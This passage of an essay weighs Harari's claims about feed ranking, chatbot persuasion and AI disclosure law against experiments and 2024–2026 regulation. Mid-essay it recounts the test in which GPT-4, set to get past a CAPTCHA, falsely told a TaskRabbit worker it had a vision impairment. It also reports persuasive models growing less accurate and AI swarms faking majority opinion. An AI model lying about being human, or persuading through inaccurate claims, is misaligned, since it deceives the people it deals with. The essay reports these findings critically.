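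In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a newest-first feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of turning ranking on and off without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Turning ranking off did not change users' politics, as in Meta's trial. But among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the newest-first feed, turning ranking on moved views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. It made them, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

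The asymmetry probably has to do with whom people follow. Once on the ranked feed, users began following conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after the ranking was turned off. If years of ranking had likewise shaped whom Facebook's users followed, switching it off for three months came too late to undo that. The researchers also cannot rule out that people who had chosen a newest-first feed simply react differently from others.

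So a ranking algorithm can change political opinion, which is more than the 2020 trial suggested. X's algorithm made some users more conservative, but neither switch measurably changed how people felt about the opposing party, so this isn't the damage Harari describes.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the longest trial so far, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion, another also lowered insults, and a third added news from credible outlets. Together, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for partisan violence. They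 slightly increased the time people spent on X and slightly reduced it on Facebook and Reddit, which suggests that a calmer feed need not cost a company much.

The effect in this successful trial is about as large as the ones that the 2020 trials could not distinguish from zero. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than their headlines do, and both point to a small effect when researchers change one person's feed. Stray and colleagues could alter only desktop browsers, so participants' phones still showed the usual ranking. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who write posts would adapt. That is plausible, but these trials do not test that part of Harari's claim. The Polish party that blamed Facebook's 2018 changes for its turn to negative posts was describing an effect on writers, which trials that give different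 feeds to scattered readers will not detect.

### A whole platform, simulated

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) avoided this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by simulating every user. They had a language model play 500 users, with profiles drawn from an American election survey. The users could write posts, repost others' and choose whom to follow. After 10,000 steps they had sorted themselves into partisan clusters, and a tenth of them had at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers than moderate ones.

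The researchers conclude that these problems can arise without engagement ranking. Their basic version doesn't quite show that, because half of each user's feed consisted of widely reposted material from strangers. A variant that replaced that half with a newest-first selection provides better evidence. Attention became far more equal, and the most popular user's following fell from about 200 to 56, but users still clustered by party, and the link between extreme views and influence got stronger. The version that favoured empathetic and reasoned posts had the least clustering and the weakest link, but most of the clustering remained.

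If real people behave like this, Harari blames the algorithms for something that users would partly do by themselves. That is far from certain, because a language model playing a Republican from a short profile may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real one would. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a partial check on the method, from a simulation with 13,835 artificial users. Adding news to their feeds raised their engagement with news, in the same direction as in a comparable trial on people. This offers some reassurance about how simulated users react to posts, but hardly any about whom they choose to follow.

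### From attention to intimacy

Harari's second claim concerns chatbots, which can write hateful posts and hold conversations, whereas the old algorithms could only promote such posts. In his New York Times essay of September 2024, he argues that the contest is therefore moving "from attention to intimacy". An intimate friend can change someone's mind in a way that mass media cannot, and software can now offer what looks like friendship to millions of people at once. He calls this fake intimacy because the bot does not need feelings for the person to become attached to it.

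He also returns to his 2023 warning about arguing with bots. People who debate politics with a disguised bot "lose twice", he writes, because they waste their time and reveal things about themselves that help the bot argue more persuasively.

To show that such deception is possible, he cites a test in which experimenters instructed GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. GPT-4 asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the experimenters had GPT-4 reason aloud about what to do, and it then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

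As an example of intimacy with a bot, Harari cites Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend on the app Replika. When he described his plan, it replied, "That's very wise." Harari grants that the idea was Chail's own and that he apparently had mental difficulties beforehand, but expects bots to do much of their harm to vulnerable people like him. He also cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and lost his job after saying so in public.

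None of these cases combines disguise with intimacy. The TaskRabbit worker was deceived but had no attachment to GPT-4. Lemoine worked on LaMDA and Chail used an AI companion app, so both knew they were talking to software. If people can become attached to software they know is software, unmasking bots would remove only part of the danger.

### What happens when people argue with a bot

Lin and colleagues (2025) have since measured how far a chatbot can move political opinions. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, voters in the United States, Canada and Poland discussed an election with a model that argued for one of the candidates. In the American trial, held before the 2024 election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The model supporting Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris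 voters. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points.

These are large effects for a single conversation, and they support Harari's view that talking to people persuades them more than showing them posts. But the participants knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to do so for a study. A campaign would first have to get voters to spend several minutes with its bot, so scarce attention would still limit its reach.

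The second of Harari's two losses holds up less well. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Training a model to persuade and instructing it well helped most, and the training raised its effect by as much as 51 percent. The models persuaded people by packing their replies with factual claims, and they became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

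A bot, then, does not need to learn much about someone to change their mind, and intimacy may matter less than Harari thinks. His fear of propagandists using personal secrets looks overdone on this evidence, and plain misinformation delivered fluently looks like the bigger problem. But the trial used single conversations, so it provides little evidence about what a companion bot could do after thousands of messages.

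Persuasive software can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 argue against it with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, used a model as a mediator for small groups. It drafted a statement from the members' opinions that the group might endorse, then revised it after their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their groups became less divided.

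Harari's essay allows for good uses, such as AI teachers and doctors. These two trials go further, because they concern political talk, which he expects bots to ruin. In both, the researchers gave the model a constructive goal, but a party or a foreign government could give the same technology a different one.

### Counting bots, and counting ads

In *Nexus*, Harari supports his warning with the figure that bots produce up to about 30 percent of what appears on Twitter. The figure comes from a 2022 estimate by Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, that bots made up around 5 percent of users and produced between 20.8 and 29.2 percent of content. Harari's figure is thus the top of one company's range, and the estimate predates chatbots that could write convincing posts at scale. It also counts posts whether or not anyone reads them, so a bot that publishes a thousand times a day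 to nobody raises the figure without affecting any conversation. Many automated accounts harmlessly post weather reports or headlines.

A large number of bots could still do harm without persuading anyone in an argument. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) describe groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate with each other and join online communities. They worry most that such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view, so that real people adopt it or fall silent. This is closer to Harari's idea of a broken conversation than the lone seductive chatbot is. The article is a forecast, though, and does not measure how often this happens or whether it works.

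Campaigns have taken up the technology. Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) that spending on such ads in the US midterm elections was more than 3,000 times what it had been in 2024. This shows that campaigns think the ads are worth buying, or that they are cheap to make, but it doesn't measure the ads' effect on votes. An earlier trial gives some reason to doubt that they have much. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* covers about 63,000 users, some of whom had political ads removed from their feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates, though most of the presidential ads had targeted the parties' own supporters. Those ads predate generative AI, and an AI-made video might be more persuasive.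 But it is still an ad that people watch or scroll past, so it belongs to the contest for attention that Harari thinks is ending.

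## Self-correcting mechanisms and rules for algorithms and bots, 2024 to 2026

In *Nexus*, Harari relies on self-correcting mechanisms, rather than more information, to repair the democratic conversation. These are standing arrangements by which an institution finds, admits and repairs its own errors. Voters can remove a government that has failed, and courts can overrule its officials. Reporters win readers by exposing mistakes, and scientists make their names by showing that earlier scientists were wrong. Each arrangement gives people a reason to look for errors. An institution that claims to be infallible has no such arrangement, because creating one would mean admitting that it can be wrong.

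Harari's main contrast is between the Bible and the US Constitution, according to Johnson (2025) in *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*. Both texts accepted slavery. The tenth commandment forbids coveting a neighbour's slave, and believers who think God wrote it can't amend it, so generations of rabbis reinterpreted it. The Constitution's opening words, "We the People", present it as the work of humans, and Article V sets out how they may change it.

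The contrast is a little too simple. Americans abolished slavery by amendment only in 1865, after a civil war, so a procedure for correction achieves little until enough people are willing to use it. Reinterpretation has also changed what many religions teach. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* makes the more careful claim that science is often self-correcting and religion often is not.

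Harari uses the history of printing to argue against the belief that truth wins when information flows freely. In *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024), an abridgement of his New York Times essay, he writes that the first best sellers in print were inflammatory religious tracts and witch-hunting manuals. The best-known manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, included stories of witches who stole men's penises. Witch trials peaked around 1600, more than a century after the book appeared, so the book can't fully explain them. But this doesn't undermine Harari's argument, because the flood of printed books plainly did not stop people from believing in witches.

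### Who can correct a news feed

Johnson objects that software companies already correct themselves by releasing a product, listening to complaints and fixing it within weeks. For example, he says, ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI made GPT-5 less warm, and the company restored the warmth in the next version.

That example supports Harari more than Johnson. The company made its correction because users disliked losing the emotional tone that Harari worries about. Facebook also constantly adjusted its feed using data on what people clicked. When companies respond to user feedback, they correct their products in ways that keep people using them. This doesn't help people who are harmed by a product without being customers, as many Rohingya were.

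Correcting a ranking algorithm in the public interest requires people who can notice the harm, prove it and order a change. At Facebook, employees, political parties and activists from Myanmar all raised the alarm. Proving the harm was harder than noticing it, because only the company held the logs. Only Zuckerberg had the power to order a change, and voters can't remove him.

In the Center for Humane Technology's transcript of his October 2024 event with Harari, Aza Raskin said leaked documents showed that Facebook could reduce misinformation and hate speech by removing the share button from a post after two reshares. Users could still have copied and pasted the post, so nobody would have been censored. Raskin said the company refused because the change slightly reduced engagement. Even if he overstates how well the change would have worked, the company was judging the harm while it stood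 to lose engagement by reducing it.

Outsiders have begun to get some access to platforms' data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts, but outsiders cannot show what the ranking does without such data.

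### Banning counterfeit humans

Harari's best-known proposal is to treat bots that pass themselves off as people much as the law treats counterfeit money. States punish counterfeiters severely because trade would suffer if people couldn't trust banknotes. In Fortune's *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail* (2023), he called for prison terms for executives who allow such bots. At the 2024 event he compared democracy to a group of people standing in a circle and talking. Robots then join the circle and speak loudly and persuasively, and nobody can tell which speakers are human.

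Harari's proposed ban is in effect a disclosure requirement, since he welcomes AI doctors and teachers provided that they identify themselves as AI. Requiring only disclosure makes the proposal easier to defend against the objection that it restricts free speech. Harari answers that free speech is a human right and bots have no rights. His answer is incomplete, because a person with rights usually runs the bot, and other people may want to read what it writes. But a label leaves the message intact, and the person running the bot loses only the ability to deceive readers about who is speaking.

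Enforcement is the bigger difficulty, because people have no equivalent of the security features that let any shopkeeper check a banknote. Harari suggested a substitute in a May 2023 discussion with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*, he proposed that people open social media accounts by going to a physical building and signing a piece of paper.

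Someone could still sign the paper and hand the account to a bot. But an operator who wanted ten thousand fake accounts would need ten thousand people to visit an office, which would make large swarms hard to assemble. The serious drawback is the loss of anonymity. A government that jails its critics would want the list of signatures, which would include people like the activists who warned Facebook about Myanmar. An independent body could check that an applicant is human and pass the platform a code instead of a name, but users would have to trust that body, and a dictatorship could refuse to allow one.

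The European Union now has a rule close to what Harari wants. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. An amendment in July postponed other parts of the Act but not this one, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A related duty, to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, has applied to older systems since 2 December. The penalty is a fine rather than prison, and it can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

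The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. One notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but the Commission expects repeated reminders for AI companions, to which people may become attached. It also wants AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. This would be useful in politics, where people may care more about who pays for a bot than whether it is one.

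The gaps are large, though. The duty falls on whoever provides the AI system, and a platform that only carries a bot's posts has no duty under the Act. The rule also does not cover someone who asks a chatbot for a hundred political comments and posts them by hand, because readers never deal with the AI directly. A separate rule requires labels on AI-written text about public affairs, but it exempts private individuals and any text for which a human editor takes responsibility.

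The Commission also defines interaction as a two-way exchange, so Article 50 would probably not cover a bot that only likes and reposts. Harari wants such bots covered too. He said that when a story spreads on Twitter, readers need to know whether people or bots are pushing it, and bots can do that without talking to anybody. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the rule anyway. Article 50 therefore mostly binds companies that can be identified and fined, which is worth doing but will not rid the public conversation of bots.

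Harari wrote in 2024 that nobody had bothered to outlaw fake humans, because until AI came along nobody could make them. But since 2019 California has forbidden using a bot to mislead a Californian about its artificial nature in order to sell something or influence a vote. A clear disclosure satisfies the law. It is hard to enforce against an anonymous operator because it requires showing an intent to deceive. Since January 2026 another California law has required companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI where a reasonable user might take them for human, and to remind users known to be minors every three hours that they are not human.

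### Liability for what an algorithm promotes

Harari is wary of asking platforms to censor people, even those who publish lies or hateful conspiracy theories. He would leave the post alone and hold the company responsible for promoting it. As in his account of Myanmar, he reasons that the algorithm could have promoted something harmless, so the company should answer for the choice.

Every way of ordering a feed promotes something. Newest-first favours whoever posts most often, which suits spammers and bots. Alphabetical order would favour people whose names come early in the alphabet. A court would need a baseline, and if it chose newest-first, a cautious company could avoid lawsuits by switching to that, even though the 2020 Facebook trial found more untrustworthy sources in such feeds. A company might also bury anything contentious, including accurate reports of a massacre, and people whose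 posts were buried would not feel much freer than if the posts had been deleted.

Harari also leaves open what the company would be liable for. A newspaper that prints a hateful but lawful article on its front page has promoted it, but in the United States the article's targets usually can't sue. Treating an algorithm like an editor would give its owner an editor's responsibilities, along with the same freedom to promote hateful material that is lawful.

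American federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In the Rohingya case, the Ninth Circuit counted them as publishing other people's words, which Section 230 protects. The Third Circuit took a view much closer to Harari's in *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024. A ten-year-old girl had died after copying a choking "challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. The judges held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's claim based on it. They drew on a Supreme Court opinion from that summer, which had treated a platform's selection of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. A company that loses its Section 230 defence on this ground can therefore try a First Amendment defence.

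Other claimants have avoided the question by suing over a platform's design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over addictive features such as endless scrolling. Her lawyers did not have to show that any particular post had harmed her. But she could point to her own injury, while the harm that Harari cares most about has no individual victim. If algorithms make millions of people slightly worse at talking to each other, it is hard to see who would sue or how a jury would calculate the damages.

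The Digital Services Act suits that sort of harm better. It requires the largest platforms to explain how they rank posts, offer a feed not based on profiling the user, and assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, rather than making them pay for each bad recommendation. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design, including its personalised recommendations, was addictive and broke the Act. That case too is about compulsive use. A decision that a ranking had damaged political debate would test Harari's idea more directly, but the evidence on how much damage ranking does is weak.

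### Eyes before teeth

Harari thinks specific rules will always lag behind systems that learn and change, so he wants institutions that can keep track of those systems. He calls regulations the teeth and says "before teeth, we need eyes". He proposes an international body with excellent staff and access to the newest technology. It would explain to governments and the public what is happening, but it would not regulate. He says most governments can't tell hype from reality, and he names Colombia, Egypt and Bangladesh as countries that need independent advice.

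The body would need a lot of public money, because good researchers want the latest machines as well as high salaries. His interviewer put the budget of the US government's AI Safety Institute at about $10 million, when OpenAI had billions. Harari argues that a treaty to fund such a body would be easier to police than a ban on autonomous weapons, because a country can hide a weapons laboratory but not whether it has paid its contribution.

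This is the most practical of his proposals, but it has the least backing so far. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but its forty experts summarise research for governments and have no laboratory. Money alone would not be enough, because an institution meant to examine how a company works also needs the power to demand its records. The UN investigators in Myanmar had competent people and a mandate, and still could not get the figures they needed from Facebook.

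### Four principles, and the need for shared facts

*Nexus* also sets out four principles for democracies that use powerful information technology. Benevolence means that whoever collects information about people should use it to help them, as a family doctor does, and not to manipulate them. Decentralization means keeping that information in many separate places, even if a single database would be more efficient. Mutuality means that if governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch them more closely too. The last principle is that systems must leave people room to rest and to change, so that an old record or a prediction doesn't determine what they can become.

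Of the four, mutuality applies most clearly to news feeds. Facebook knew a great deal about its users, but they learned only from a leak how many points a comment was worth. Benevolence is much vaguer, because a platform that shows people what they click on can always say it is serving them, and the experiments suggest users do want some of the outrage.

In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari repeats his 2021 argument for decentralization, that the American system has no single point for an AI to capture. This is more reassuring about a takeover of government than about the democratic conversation, because a country with fifty governors may still hold most of its public debate on a few platforms.

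The critic Steven Poole complained in a review of *Nexus* that Harari's answer amounts to keeping liberal democracy. That is a fair description of the four principles. A supporter of privacy law and the separation of powers could have accepted them all before social media existed, and a legislator couldn't use them to work out how many points a comment should earn. But the complaint doesn't apply to the rule on counterfeit humans, which no democracy needed in 1990. Keeping liberal democracy is also not a trivial aim if Harari is right that it is in danger.

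A harder problem is that self-correction depends on people agreeing about some facts. An election removes a bad government only if the losers accept the count, and a newspaper can expose a lie only to readers who believe the newspaper. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, made a similar point when she appeared with Harari in London on 5 October 2026. *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the evening, reports her as saying that democracy and accountability weaken without shared facts.

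Harari's remedies need legislatures to agree on new laws, but he thinks algorithms are destroying people's ability to agree. If he were entirely right, no legislature could pass his proposals. The European Union has passed versions of two of them, which suggests that the democratic conversation there still works well enough to produce legislation. The United States has the same platforms but no comparable federal law, which may have more to do with the First Amendment and Congress than with algorithms.

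### Harari in 2026

In his interviews since July 2026, Harari has talked less about feeds and more about control. He told El País that AI is an agent, not a tool, because a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, but an AI weapon could choose its own target. He had already told Bengio's audience in 2023 that AI was the first technology able to make decisions, and when *Nexus* came out, he called AI an "alien agent" in Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*.

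Describing algorithms as agents is in tension with Harari's proposal on liability, because a company can then blame the algorithm for a decision. He seems aware of this danger. At Davos in January 2026, he warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could shift accountability away from people and institutions, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026*. Employers are already responsible for much of what their staff do at work, and the law could make companies responsible for their software in the same way without settling whether the software has a will of its own.

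In August he told The Economist that AI would take over within ten years if companies kept accelerating, but that this was not inevitable. ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026) gives the interview in Russian translation. He called talk of inevitability irresponsible, and mocked Elon Musk for presenting himself as powerless while running one of the largest AI companies. He also argued that people who despise journalists and editors still read the news, but have shifted their trust to the algorithm that chooses it for them. But people may scroll through a feed out of habit without trusting it.

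At the London event he made his firmest demand, "don't race to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he says he does not want to stop AI development and would use existing systems in medicine and transport. He argues that less intelligent beings have never controlled more intelligent ones, and that chickens, for example, don't control humans. But humans have courts and elections, which chickens lack, and voters regularly remove politicians who are cleverer than they are. He is right that nobody knows whether such institutions could control something as far above us as we are above chickens.

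He has also begun to advise individuals, suggesting, when asked in London what ordinary people can do, that they join communities of real people they trust. In November he again discussed AI with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a Microsoft publication.

Harari has added to his remedies more than he has changed them. In 2024 he mainly asked for a slower pace, and said that nobody really expected everyone to stop because of the 2023 open letter he had signed calling for a pause. By late 2026 he was naming something that companies should not build. Labeling bots or suing over news feeds would do little about it, since both work only if humans can still enforce the law.
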